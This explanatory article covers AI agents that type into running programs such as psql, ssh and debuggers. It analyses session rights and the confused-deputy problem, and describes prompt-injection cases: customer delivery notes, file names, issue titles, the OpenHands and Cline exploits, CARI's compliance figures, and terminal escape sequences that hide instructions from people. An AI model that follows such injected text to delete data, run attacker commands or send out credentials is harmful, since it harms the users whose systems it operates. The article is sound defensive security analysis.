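# AI agents that send input to running programs: the risk from untrusted text and the controls that limit damage

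## Running programs and the tools that let an agent type into them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. Many agents can run commands on a computer. Some can also start a program, leave it open and send it more input while it runs, much as a person does at a terminal. The program might be a database client, a debugger, an installer or a login to another machine. Much ordinary technical work needs this ability, but it creates a security problem because agents also read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, customer messages and log files. That text can affect what the agent types next, and the program acts on that input with whatever rights it has.

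### Processes, terminals and agents

A process is a running program. It has the rights of the account that started it, so a process started by an administrator can usually do what the administrator can. Standard input is the stream a process reads from, which carries what a person types or another program sends, and standard output is the stream it prints its results to. Both streams carry plain bytes, with no record of who composed them.

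Some programs don't display a prompt, or won't start at all, unless they are connected to a terminal. A pseudo-terminal (PTY) solves this by simulating a keyboard and screen in software. The operating system provides it as two connected ends. The program uses one end as its terminal, and the controlling software holds the other. The pseudo-terminal also performs some of a terminal's other functions, such as turning the byte for Ctrl-C into an interrupt, so software that can write to it can stop a stuck program as well as respond to its prompts.

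An interpreter is a program that reads code and runs it as it arrives. The shell bash is an interpreter for operating-system commands, and Python has one for its own code. A database client works similarly, but it passes queries to a server. While any of these programs waits for input, it displays a program prompt, which may be a ready sign such as "(gdb)" or a question such as "continue? (yes/no)". A program prompt is different from the prompt that a person gives to a language model.

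An agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, offers it tools, carries out its tool calls and applies the rules. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the software in Codex, the company's coding agent, calls the model, performs the actions that the model's output indicates, such as tool calls, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels.

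Outsiders can influence the agent at that last step through untrusted text, which is any text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the results of tool calls as one long text, so it can follow an instruction in a file instead of the user's request.

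### One-shot commands and sessions

The simplest way to let an agent use a computer is the one-shot command. The model supplies a command, and the harness starts a process, waits for it to end, and returns the output. This works well for listing files or running tests, but badly for programs that don't end by themselves. *pi-unified-exec*, a third-party port of Codex's tools to the coding agent Pi, exists because Pi's built-in shell tool blocks until the process exits. With a development server or a Python prompt, the agent must either set a very long timeout and wait it out, or hit the timeout and lose the process.

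Many interactive programs can also run as a single command. Most database clients accept a query on the command line, and many installers have an option that answers yes to every prompt. An agent needs an interactive session when the next input depends on the last output. *terminal-mcp 0.1.5*, a small terminal server for agents, makes roughly the same distinction. It offers a one-shot tool for predictable commands and a separate set of tools for work that takes an unpredictable number of steps.

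That second kind of work needs a session, which is a process kept open across several tool calls, together with the state it has built up, such as a working directory, variables, a login or a half-finished database transaction. A write call is a tool call that sends text or keystrokes to a process already running. The documentation page *Shell & Process Tools*, for another agent, gives a basic example in which the agent starts a command in the background, immediately gets an identifier, reads the output, writes "yes", and kills the process when it is no longer needed. The page adds that the written text should always end with a line break. Without one, most programs keep waiting, as they would if a person typed a word without pressing Enter.

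A debugging session in the terminal-mcp documentation shows why the process has to stay alive. The agent investigates a bug using gdb, a debugger that can pause a program and inspect its memory.

1. The agent opens a session running bash and gives it a tag, "gdb1". All later calls use this tag.
2. It writes the line that starts gdb on the faulty program, then reads the output until it finds gdb's ready sign.
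3. It writes "break main", an instruction to pause at the start of the program's main function, and reads the confirmation.
4. It writes "run" and waits for the word "Breakpoint" to appear, for up to five seconds.
5. It writes "next" to execute a single line of the program, and reads where the program now stands.
6. It writes "print" with the name of a variable, and reads the value.
7. It closes the session, which ends the process.

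A person could put all these commands in a script only after deciding which variable to look at, which depends on where the program stopped. According to the server's documentation, the agent should read the result of each write before choosing the next input, and should never send several commands based on a guess about what the screen will show.

The prompts in a remote login also vary. A first connection to a server may produce a question about the server's identity, then perhaps a request for a password (covered in a later section). If the machine already holds a key, there may be neither. Installer prompts vary in similar ways.

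### EnIGMA and the tools that followed

In 2024, Abramovich, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues presented EnIGMA, an early research system built around this idea. It was an agent for capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a program or a server to find a hidden string. The team started from SWE-agent, a coding agent whose shell could not handle programs that wait for input, and added two "interactive agent tools", one that drove a debugger and one that held open a connection to a remote server. Each kept its program running alongside the agent's main shell, so the agent could set a breakpoint, run other commands in the shell, and return to the debugger. The team tested EnIGMA on 390 challenges from four benchmarks and reported the best results to that date on several of the benchmarks. EnIGMA also had other additions, including demonstrations and summaries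 of long outputs, so the overall result is weak evidence of how much the interactive tools contributed.

EnIGMA's tools were made for two kinds of program and had named commands for the usual actions. The tools in later products can start almost any program and send it almost any text.

#### Codex

OpenAI's tools for Codex changed design a few times. The commit *Unified execution (#3288)* (a commit is a recorded change to source code) introduced an experimental tool called unified_exec, which used a single field, "input", both to launch commands and to type into running programs. If the call gave no session identifier, the harness treated the field as a command to launch. If the call gave one, the harness joined the strings in the field and wrote them to the running process.

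A later commit, *chore: align unified_exec (#5442)*, split the tool in two, which brought back a division that an older experimental version of Codex's shell had already used:

- exec_command starts a program in a pseudo-terminal. The model must supply "cmd", the command. It may also choose the shell (bash by default), whether to run it as a login shell, how many milliseconds to wait for output before the call returns, and how much output to return at most.
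- write_stdin sends input to a program that is already running. The model supplies "session_id", a number, and "chars", the bytes to write, with the same two optional limits.

Both return the output so far and the time elapsed. The result can also include a session identifier if the program is still open, or an exit code if it has ended. The arguments of write_stdin do not include the name of the program that will receive the bytes, so identifying it requires looking up what the session has been doing.

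If "chars" is empty, the call writes nothing and only collects output. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration, limits this wait to five minutes by default. The Pi port decodes escape codes before writing, so the model can also send input that isn't readable text, such as Ctrl-C, an end-of-input signal or an arrow key.

In the original commit, users had to set an experimental flag in the configuration. OpenAI's *Config basics* now lists the feature as stable and on by default everywhere except Windows. Most people who run Codex therefore have an agent that can type into running programs, even if they never chose to enable it.

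#### Visual Studio Code

Microsoft's code editor added write calls to fill a gap in its existing tools. Until version 1.115, the agent could only read the output of background terminals, using a tool called get_terminal_output. This was a problem because the editor moves a command to the background when it runs past its time limit. If a command stopped to wait for input, it would time out and move to the background, where the agent could see what input was needed but could not send it.

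Visual Studio Code (2026) added the send_to_terminal tool in its April 8, 2026 release. The agent chooses a background terminal and sends it input, then reads the result through an older tool. In the release notes' example, an SSH session (an encrypted login to another machine) times out while waiting for a password, and the agent then sends the input and completes the connection. The same release has an experimental setting that notifies the agent when a background command finishes or needs input, so the agent no longer has to keep checking, and a program's request for input can trigger the agent's next step.

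#### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can instruct through chat apps. Its exec tool starts a command and, by default, waits up to ten seconds for it to finish. If the command is still running after that, the tool returns the status "running", a session identifier and the most recent output. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* lets the model switch on a pseudo-terminal for programs that need one.

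A second tool, process, handles everything after that. It can list sessions, read their output and kill them. According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, four of its actions send input, each to the session whose identifier the model gives:

| Action | What else the model supplies | What the program receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| write | text, and optionally a signal that the input ends there | the text, on standard input |
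| send-keys | keys, such as Up, Enter or Ctrl-C | the bytes that those keys produce |
| submit | nothing | a carriage return, as from the Enter key |
| paste | a block of text | the text, by default between markers that identify it as pasted |

Programs that recognise the markers do not treat a line break inside pasted text as a press of Enter. The full text can therefore stay on the input line until a separate call submits it.

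In OpenClaw, ordinary commands that are still running when the agent finishes a reply keep running, and the agent can return to them later. It can also see processes that its parent sessions started. A program may therefore receive input that stems from a request quite unlike the one for which the agent opened it. "Durable" processes, which survive a restart of OpenClaw's own software, take no input because OpenClaw refuses all four actions for them.

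#### Terminal servers and tools without a write call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a harness use tools other people wrote. Anyone can publish an MCP terminal server, which gives sessions to any harness that connects to it, even one built without them. The terminal-mcp server from the debugging example has 16 session tools besides its one-shot command. Its basic write call, shell_send_line, takes a line of text and a tag, and returns only the word "sent". To learn what the line did, the agent makes another call, either for the new output or for a snapshot of the whole screen with the cursor position. Snapshots let an agent operate full-screen programs such as text editors, where the order in which characters are printed is a poor guide to their layout on the screen.

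The server also refuses to open a session directly on gdb, ssh or the common database clients, so the agent has to open a shell and start the program from there. When the program exits, the session stays open and the agent's next line goes to the shell. After a remote login, every line runs on the other machine until the agent writes "exit".

A background tool does not have to let an agent type into running programs. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes calls to run a job, look at it, wait for it and stop it, but none that types into it. Visual Studio Code was in roughly the same position before April 2026. Docker's jobs still have the same access as the agent process, so leaving out a call for typing does not limit what the command that starts a job can do.

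#### Knowing when a program waits

All these tools have to detect when a program has finished responding, and they mostly rely on guesses. Codex returns after a time the model chose. The terminal-mcp server returns output after 200 milliseconds of silence, unless the agent set it to wait for a particular word. OpenClaw marks a session as waiting for input if it can still accept input and has printed nothing for 15 seconds. A program can be silent because it is running a slow query or because it is waiting for an answer. If an agent sends text too early, the program may take it as the answer to a question it had not yet printed. Following the advice to read before each write reduces this risk but can't remove it, because a program may print something new between the read and the write.

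### The example: failing orders

The rest of the discussion uses one example. A developer at a small online shop notices that orders have been failing since the morning and asks her agent to find out why. The shop keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database, and the connection settings on her machine use the account that owns the shop's tables. That account can read and change every row and delete the tables. The agent only needs to read the data to find the cause, but it uses the owner account because that is the one already set up.

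An agent using Codex's tools could call exec_command to start psql, PostgreSQL's command-line client. The client prints its prompt and keeps running, so the result includes a session identifier, say 7. The agent then calls write_stdin with that identifier and a query for the table names, followed by a line break. It finds an orders table and writes a second query for the orders that failed today. The agent needed more than one query because it did not know the table or column names until it had looked.

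The second result has about 40 rows. Each has an order number, a time, an error message from the payment system and a delivery note. Customers type the delivery note at the checkout, and most write a few words about a gate or a neighbour. But the shop's website accepts any text that fits in the field, so a customer could enter a paragraph phrased as instructions to any software or person that reads it.

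The agent has good reason to read the notes, as a careful human engineer would, because an odd character in one of them might be breaking the payment step. Once it has read them, the customers' words are part of the text the model uses to produce its next call. Session 7 is still open at its ready sign, connected as the owner of the tables, and will accept the next line it receives.

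## What a line of input does: the receiving program and its rights

The effect of the text in a write call depends on which program is reading from the session, what that program is waiting for, and what rights it has. For example, "yes" can accept a licence, start a program or alter a database query.

### Six programs that receive "yes"

The table shows what usually happens when an agent sends "yes" and a line break to an open session, depending on which of six programs is waiting for input.

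| What is waiting | What it does with "yes" | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An installer's question | takes it as agreement | whatever the next step installs or overwrites |
| SSH's question about an unknown server | accepts the server's key and continues the login | a stored key, and no question next time |
| A shell at its ready sign | runs a program named yes, which prints "y" over and over | a session that stays busy until something interrupts it |
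| A Python interpreter | looks up a variable named yes | usually just an error message |
| A database client in mid-statement | adds the word to the unfinished statement | a statement with a different meaning, or a broken one |
| A password field | submits it as the password | usually a failed login attempt |

Most people probably have an installer in mind, and even there the effect of "yes" depends on the question. It preserves the current settings if the prompt is "Keep the existing settings?" but overwrites them if the prompt is "Replace the existing settings?"

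An SSH server proves its identity with a cryptographic key, but a client connecting for the first time has no stored copy to compare. As Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* describes, the client then shows a fingerprint (a short code derived from the key) and asks whether to continue. If the user accepts, the client stores the key and stops asking. IBM's *Host key checking* explains that stored keys are kept to detect a machine that poses as the server or sits between the two ends. A "yes" is supposed to mean that the user has checked the fingerprint, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *SSH security improvements* tells users to type it only if the fingerprint matches one on its published list. But the client can't detect whether anyone checked the list. An agent that writes "yes" because it is the usual answer skips the check for this connection and for later ones, because the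 client will compare future keys with the one it just stored. Recent versions of the client also accept the expected fingerprint in place of "yes" and make the comparison themselves.

The shell's yes program exists to feed answers to other programs. A blogger at joshtronic tried piping its output into ssh to get past ssh's question about the host key, but it didn't work, partly because ssh reads this answer from the terminal, not standard input. An agent with a pseudo-terminal doesn't have that problem, because its write calls arrive as if someone had typed them.

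According to the *psql* manual page, PostgreSQL's database client normally sends its input to the server when it reaches a semicolon, and the end of a line does not end a statement. If the agent has written a query that selects everything from the orders table but forgotten the semicolon, "yes" becomes the next word of that query. PostgreSQL would read it as a temporary name for the table, so the query would still run once a semicolon arrived. After most other unfinished statements, "yes" would cause a syntax error. If the agent had left a quotation mark open, "yes" would become part of a stored value, such as a customer's delivery note.

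The software that delivers the text may not take any of this into account. In the source code of *synaps*, a runtime for agents that work in a terminal, the tool for sending input requires only a session identifier and the text. It passes the text on unchanged, without checking which program will receive it.

### Data and commands

A program can treat its input as data or as a command. Input is data when the program's code has already fixed the possible outcomes, and the text only selects one or supplies a value. Input is a command when the program interprets the text as instructions, so the text determines which operation runs.

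One way to distinguish input that a program treats as data from input that it runs as commands is to consider the most harm that any text could do. The worst answer to an installer's question can only select the most harmful option the installer offers, while a line sent to a shell can do anything the shell's account has the rights to do. Data can still cause serious damage, for example when the installer asks whether to erase a disk.

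Several common programs look as if they take data but fail this test. A pager is a program that shows long text one screen at a time, and it reads single keys as commands, such as the space bar for the next page. In less, a widely used pager, one key starts a shell command and another opens an editor, unless someone has switched on its secure mode. An agent can also end up in a pager without asking for one. psql sends a result through a pager when the output goes to a terminal and doesn't fit on the screen. The 40 rows of failed orders would overflow a standard 24-line screen, so with the pager on, the agent's next query would reach the pager as a series of keystrokes. (The agent in the example got back to psql's ready sign, which means that the pager was off or the simulated screen was tall enough.)

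Text editors can treat input as data or as commands. In the documentation of *terminal-mcp*, an agent edits a file with vim by sending the letter "i" to enter insert mode and then sending the words to insert. Vim adds those words to the file as data. Without the "i", vim would treat their letters as editing commands, and vim also has a command that runs a shell. The effect of the input therefore depends on the editor's mode as well as on which program receives it.

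Debuggers can execute code, much as shells can. gdb has a command that runs a shell, and its "print" command, which the agent in the earlier debugging example used to inspect a variable, can also call functions inside the paused program.

psql reads two languages. SQL goes to the server, while anything that begins with an unquoted backslash is an instruction to the client itself. One backslash command opens a shell, and several others can pass query results to a program on the local machine. In the arguments of most backslash commands, the client also runs any text between backquotes as a shell command. For security purposes, an agent that can write to psql can run programs on the developer's machine, even if its task only calls for database queries.

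### Why the usual defences against injection don't carry over

Programmers have dealt with hostile input for decades, and the best-known cases are SQL injection and command injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a query by inserting text that a visitor typed into a fixed template. A quotation mark in the right place can end the inserted value early, so that the database runs the rest of the visitor's text as SQL. Command injection works the same way with a shell command.

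In both cases the developer knows which parser will read the result and which part of it came from the visitor. The developer can therefore quote the visitor's text so that the parser treats all of it as a value, or send the value separately as a parameter so that the server never parses it as SQL. psql supports both defences. PostgreSQL's manual recommends the quoted forms for variables and warns that an unquoted one could contain "unbalanced quotes, or even backslash commands". But line breaks can't be safely quoted for a shell on every platform, so psql refuses to insert a value that contains one when it has to quote that value for a shell command.

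With a write call, the model composes the whole line, so there is no template with a placeholder for the visitor's text. If a delivery note leads the agent to write a statement that deletes orders, that statement can be valid SQL with every value correctly quoted. The harm comes from the agent issuing a deletion, which quoting doesn't prevent. The receiving program can also change between calls, and text that is safe inside quotation marks in SQL may be executed as a command in a shell.

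Parameters can still help if the agent doesn't need to choose its own queries. A developer could build a tool that takes an order number and runs one fixed query with it. The developer would again know the parser, and the worst an outsider could do through that tool is look up the wrong order.

### What the terminal does to the text

A pseudo-terminal stores incoming data in an input queue until a process reads it, as described in OpenBSD's manual page on terminals. In the normal mode, called canonical mode, the terminal groups the data into lines. According to the GNU C Library manual, in the copy on Linuxtopia, most programs use this mode because it lets people correct a line before they submit it. Programs that take single-key commands or have their own line editing usually turn it off.

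The *tty(4) minix man page* explains that, in canonical mode on the MINIX operating system, queued characters become available to the program when a newline or other line break arrives. If one write call ends without a line break and another continues from there, the program receives a single line that neither call contained in full. Inspecting only the second call reveals only the end of that line. psql adds its own buffer, which collects complete lines until a semicolon arrives.

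This is easy to miss on the screen. The psql prompt ends in "=>" when the program is ready for a new statement and "->" when a statement is unfinished. The PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane, in *Changing the continuation-line prompt in psql?*, called this difference "on the subtle side" after a beginner had repeatedly forgotten the semicolon. By default the prompt also shows an unclosed quotation mark or bracket, an asterisk for an open transaction, and "#" if the user is a database superuser. An agent that reads carefully can use these signs, but they aren't proof, since a startup file or an earlier line can change what the prompt displays.

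Some characters act on the terminal or the program without appearing as text:

- Ctrl-C doesn't always interrupt the running program, because a program can set the terminal to deliver it as an ordinary key.
- Ctrl-D signals the end of input. By default it closes psql, and if the agent started psql from a shell, the shell receives whatever the agent writes next.
- The Tab key asks psql to complete a word. The manual suggests turning off line editing before pasting text that contains tabs.
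- A carriage return can turn into a newline on the way in. Arch Linux's manual page lists settings for this translation, for its reverse, and for ignoring carriage returns altogether.

An agent that copies a value from a file or database row may also copy such characters, with no visible sign of them in the output.

Long input can also be lost. According to OpenBSD's page, when the input queue is full, the terminal either sounds a bell for each new character or discards the queue's contents, depending on a setting. If it discards them, the program could receive only the last part of a long write, which might mean something quite different on its own. Linux behaves as if the bell setting were always on.

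### The gap between reading and writing

After an agent reads the screen, the model produces its next call, and the harness may wait for a person to approve it before the text reaches the program. This can take from a second to several minutes, and the program keeps running in the meantime. The terminal does not link an answer to the question that prompted it. According to the OpenBSD Handbook's *TERMIOS(4)*, data may arrive even while the program is producing output. The input waits in the queue, and whichever program reads next gets it.

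During an SSH login, an agent's input can easily reach the wrong prompt or program. Oracle's *SSH Host Keys* includes a transcript in which the user answers "yes" to accept the server's key, the client reports that it has stored the key, and a password prompt appears immediately. If an agent's first "yes" seems to have failed and the agent sends it again, the second "yes" goes into the password field. If another program has stored the key in the meantime and the machine can log in without a password, neither the key confirmation nor the password prompt appears. The remote server then runs the agent's "yes" as a command, which starts a program that prints endlessly.

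Those mistakes are mostly a nuisance, but a dropped connection could be much worse. Suppose an agent logs in to a test server and sends a command to delete a folder there, but the connection fails and the ssh program exits before the command arrives. The session falls back to the shell on the developer's own machine, which runs the command and deletes the local folder of the same name.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it. Reading before every write, as the terminal-mcp documentation advises, only shortens the gap. The harness could shorten it further by checking for new output immediately before it writes and refusing to write if there is any.

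It could also query the operating system for the pseudo-terminal's foreground process. This would catch the dropped connection, because the foreground process would change from ssh to the local shell. The query would not show which program is running at the far end of an SSH login, or whether psql is halfway through a statement.

### Session rights and the confused deputy

The program that receives the text determines what the text means, and the program's rights determine how much the text can do. Session rights are everything a session can read, change or reach when input arrives. They include the rights of the account that started the process, any open database connections or remote logins, and the networks the session can reach.

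*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of what can go wrong, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it the right to write files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

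Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and no way to keep them apart. He found problems with each obvious repair. The compiler couldn't reject every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to put output there. Rejecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected. The operators added a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

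He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give the holder the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to provide a capability for the output file, and a user with no rights to the billing file would have no capability for it.

People often apply the term "ambient authority" to Hardy's story, though his article does not use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user" and compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone judged worthy. The paper's main example is the Unix file system, where a program requests to open a file without choosing any credentials to present, and the rights it already has determine whether the request succeeds.

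Agent sessions work in much the same way. A write call selects a session, but every line sent to that session carries all of the session's rights. The sender doesn't have to specify which rights the line needs or on whose behalf they are used.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, applies Hardy's story to AI agents and proposes capabilities as the remedy. The comparison is good, but agents are in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler's code always distinguished its own statistics file from the file the user had named, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using for each. A language model reads the user's request and the delivery notes as one text, so it might misjudge whose authority it was using even if it could declare it. Miller and colleagues cautioned that removing ambient authority makes it possible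 to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it. Capabilities would probably help agents most by keeping each right small, so that a confused agent has less to misuse.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It relates this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence things that should depend only on trusted data. For agents, this means the path from the delivery note to the write call matters as well as the list of rights.

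Three kinds of session show how much the rights can vary.

A root shell runs commands as root, the account with almost unlimited rights on a Unix system. An agent might open one to install a single package and leave it open. Every later line sent to that shell then runs as root, including lines for tasks that don't need it. If the agent had instead used sudo, a program that runs a single command as root, the word "sudo" would at least have marked each command that used those extra rights.

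**An administrator's database client** has two sets of rights. On the server, it can do whatever its database role (PostgreSQL's term for an account) permits. On the local machine, it has the rights of the person who started it. The psql manual describes this for the \copy command, which can move data between a table and a local file or program. The local part runs with the local user's rights and needs no special rights in the database.

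When the receiving program is **a login on another machine**, the line runs with the remote account's rights and can reach whatever that machine can reach, which may include servers that the developer's own machine can't contact. A sandbox on the developer's machine doesn't limit what the line does on the remote one, and local rules may not apply there either. The terminal-mcp documentation requires the user's consent for destructive operations, but it exempts remote sessions unless they write to the local disk or open a connection back. An agent following that policy could delete a file on a production server without the consent it would need to delete one on a laptop.

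### How earlier input changes later lines

A session's rights and behaviour can also change while it is open. In a shell, the working directory determines which folder a relative name refers to, so a line that deletes "build" may remove temporary files in one directory and someone's work in another. Environment variables tell programs where to look for other programs and which settings to use. An alias makes one command name stand for another command. Changing any of these can change what a later line does even though its text is the same, so predicting its effect requires knowing the session's history.

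In its usual configuration, sudo doesn't ask for a password again for some minutes after a successful entry in the same terminal. If a person types the password for one approved command, the agent's next sudo command in that session would run without a password prompt.

psql has many forms of state, and some of them give very short inputs a large effect. An open transaction is a group of changes that the database has not yet made permanent. If an earlier line deleted a thousand rows inside a transaction, the word "COMMIT" makes the deletion permanent, and "ROLLBACK" undoes it. Someone who sees only "COMMIT" can't tell whether it saves a thousand deletions or nothing at all. By default there is no open transaction, and psql commits each statement as soon as it succeeds. An earlier line could have switched this off, in which case changes stay provisional until a commit, and are lost if the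 session ends first. Another command, \watch, keeps repeating a query every two seconds. If no new query is waiting, it repeats the last one sent, whatever that was.

Names can also change meaning. PostgreSQL looks for a table called "orders" in a list of schemas, which are named groups of tables, and an earlier line can change that list. According to the PostgreSQL manual, if untrusted users have access to a database whose schemas are not securely arranged, a session should begin by removing from the list any schema that everyone can write to. Otherwise one of those users might create an object there that a later query uses by mistake.

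The most relevant case for agents is psql's \connect command, which opens a new connection, perhaps to switch from the live database to a test copy. If the new connection fails in a script, psql closes the old one, partly so that the script can't accidentally continue in the wrong database. In an interactive session, psql keeps the old connection as a convenience for people who mistype a name. An agent that uses a pseudo-terminal gets this interactive behavior, so if it overlooks the error message, its next line goes to the live database.

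### The failing orders under two database roles

In the shop's example, session 7 is connected as the owner of the database tables, and the agent has just read roughly 40 delivery notes. The developer could instead have created a role for this kind of work with read-only access to those tables. The table compares what several lines the agent might send next would do.

| The agent's next line | As the owner | As the read-only role |
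| --- | --- | --- |
| A query for more failed orders | returns the rows | returns the same rows |
| A statement that deletes today's orders | deletes them, permanently unless a transaction is open | the server refuses |
| A statement that removes the whole table | removes it | the server refuses |
| A query for every customer's address | returns the addresses | returns them too, if the role can read that table |
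| The backslash command that opens a shell | runs as the developer on her machine | runs as the developer on her machine |

The read-only role would not have slowed the agent down, since finding the cause only requires reading. Both refusals come from the server checking the role's rights, so they don't depend on anyone recognising a bad instruction. It makes no difference whether the deletion came from the developer, a mistake by the model, or a customer's note.

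The developer has to make the agent log in as the read-only role from the start, though. If the agent logs in as the owner and then switches to the read-only role, a later line can switch back. A session setting that makes transactions read-only has the same weakness, because a later line can change the setting.

Even then, the last two rows of the table remain a problem. The role can still read customers' addresses unless the developer also limits which tables and columns it can read. The local shell still has all of the developer's rights. Her connection settings for the owner account are on the same machine, and if the password is there too, such as in psql's password file, a line of input could open a new connection as the owner. To prevent this, she would have to run the client under an account, or on a machine, that has no access to the owner's password.

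## How untrusted text reaches the input, and how often agents pass it on

The shop's agent has read about 40 delivery notes, and its next write call will go to psql, a database client running with the owner's rights. A customer's words in those notes can affect that call in two ways. The agent may copy some of them into the line it writes, and psql may read part of the copied text as a command. The words may also persuade the agent to compose a harmful line itself. Escaping, the standard fix for hostile input, prevents psql from reading copied text as a command, but it doesn't stop the agent from being persuaded.

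### Copied text

Copying a note into a query can go wrong even when the note is harmless. Suppose the agent suspects that the note "Please don't ring the bell" is breaking the payment step, so it writes a query for all orders with the same note. SQL uses single quotation marks around text values, so the apostrophe in "don't" ends the value early. The agent's closing quotation mark then starts a new value that has no end. psql waits for the rest and treats the agent's next line as part of that value.

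A hostile customer could use the same gap for SQL injection. File names can cause the same problem in a shell, because Unix allows almost any character in them, including semicolons and line breaks. The title of a support ticket can also cause it if the agent pastes the title into a command.

In SQL, the agent could escape the note by doubling the apostrophe, so the database would read the whole note as one value. This works because copied text can only do harm if the program parses the text's start or end in the wrong place.

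A capable model will probably do this in most cases. When it doesn't, the harness can't correct the mistake, because it receives a finished line and can't tell which words to escape. A developer who wants a guarantee has to keep the model from copying the text itself, for instance with a fixed-query tool like the one described earlier.

### Persuasion

Untrusted text can persuade an agent without containing a command. A delivery note could describe, in plain English, a clean-up that supposedly fixes failed payments, and the agent might translate the description into SQL. Escaping can't help here, because the agent wrote the whole statement as a command.

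In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in files that coding assistants read. Most of the instructions only described an action, such as creating a user account, and the assistants worked out the commands. One assistant, told to look for cloud credentials, searched the entire disk and then narrowed the search to the home directories. An outsider who persuades an agent to act can therefore rely on it to find the right program and write the commands, without the knowledge of the program and its language that they would need if the agent only copied their text.

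File names and ticket titles are the usual examples of copying, but attackers can also use them to persuade an agent. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Windsurf, a coding editor that added file names to the text its model reads, so an instruction in a file name could lead the assistant to send data to an outsider. Willison (2026) describes a similar weakness at Cline, a coding-agent project that used an agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) in its code repository. Anyone could open an issue, its title went into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. A title phrased as an error message with a suggested fix could get the agent to install a package that ran the attacker's code.

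Some attacks combine copying and persuasion. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, a web page told OpenHands, a coding agent, to copy shell commands from the page and paste them into its terminal tool, and the agent did so on the first try. Escaping the copied text would have stopped the commands from working, but the agent had been persuaded to run them, so it had no reason to escape them.

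### When a program's output shapes the next input

In a session, the model bases each line of input on output from the same program that will receive it. Reading that output before every write prevents many mistakes, but it also means that the output is usually the newest text in the model's context when it generates the next input.

Outsiders can influence this output in several ways:

- Database rows contain whatever customers or other users entered.
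- Web servers often log the address a visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser reported, and the visitor can choose both.
- Error messages often repeat the input that caused them, and the author of a software package writes the package's own messages.
- A remote machine can send a banner, a short text that appears at login. Whoever runs the machine, or has broken into it, chooses the words.

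An agent can't ignore every instruction in a program's output, because many are legitimate. Installers show which key to press, and package managers often print the command that fixes a problem.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested whether agents are more likely to follow an instruction when it comes as a reply to their own action. The team built a small to-do application and asked a coding agent to repair a failing test. The attacker controlled only the backend, the service that stored the data and answered the agent's requests. In one experiment, the agent received the same malicious text in one of three places: a debugging document, a log of the current failure, or the error message that the backend returned to the agent's own request. The task included an instruction to inspect that place, so the model always read the text.

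| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini followed it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to its own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure covers 45 trials, 15 for each of three malicious actions. The difference is very large, but where the text appeared may not explain all of it. The text was phrased as advice on recovering from a failure, which suits an error message better than a document. But a real attacker would also match the wording to the location, so this doesn't make the result much less worrying.

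In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that models often give more weight to instructions in a tool's result than to those in its description. They therefore used a malicious tool's description only to get the agent to call the tool, and put the harmful instruction in the result. All six coding agents they tested ran the attacker's commands, although the victim first had to connect the agent to the attacker's tool.

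The delivery notes in the shop's database fall between a log and a live reply. They arrive in direct response to the agent's query, but customers wrote them in advance and can't react to what the agent does next. An attacker who controls a remote machine can adapt its replies to the agent's actions. Fu and colleagues tested this with a service that released a new instruction only after the agent had carried out the previous one. The first two steps collected network information, and the third sent out fake credentials. All three models in this test completed all three steps in each of their 15 trials.

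A live service can also keep an agent retrying a task. In another of the team's tests, the service kept returning failure messages and instructions to continue until the agent's hundredth attempt. In the successful attacks, the agents did all 100 rounds and used about 2,000 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as on the normal task. A limit on the number of steps would have ended the loop sooner, but the harness had none.

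### Terminal escape sequences

A program's output can also contain escape sequences, which are bytes that a terminal acts on instead of displaying. Programs use them to set colours, move the cursor and erase lines. A stranger's text can contain them too, and the terminal can act on them if the text reaches it unchanged.

Terminal escape sequences can give a person and an agent different versions of the same output. Suppose a log line contains an instruction to the agent, followed by a sequence that erases the line. A person watching the terminal sees nothing unusual, but if the harness passes the raw output to the model, the model receives the instruction.

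Some harnesses render the terminal screen and give the model the result instead of the raw output, as terminal-mcp does with its snapshots. The model then won't see text that escape sequences erased, but it may be misled by what they drew. For instance, untrusted text could overwrite an error message, imitate psql's prompt while a shell is waiting for input, or draw a fake password prompt.

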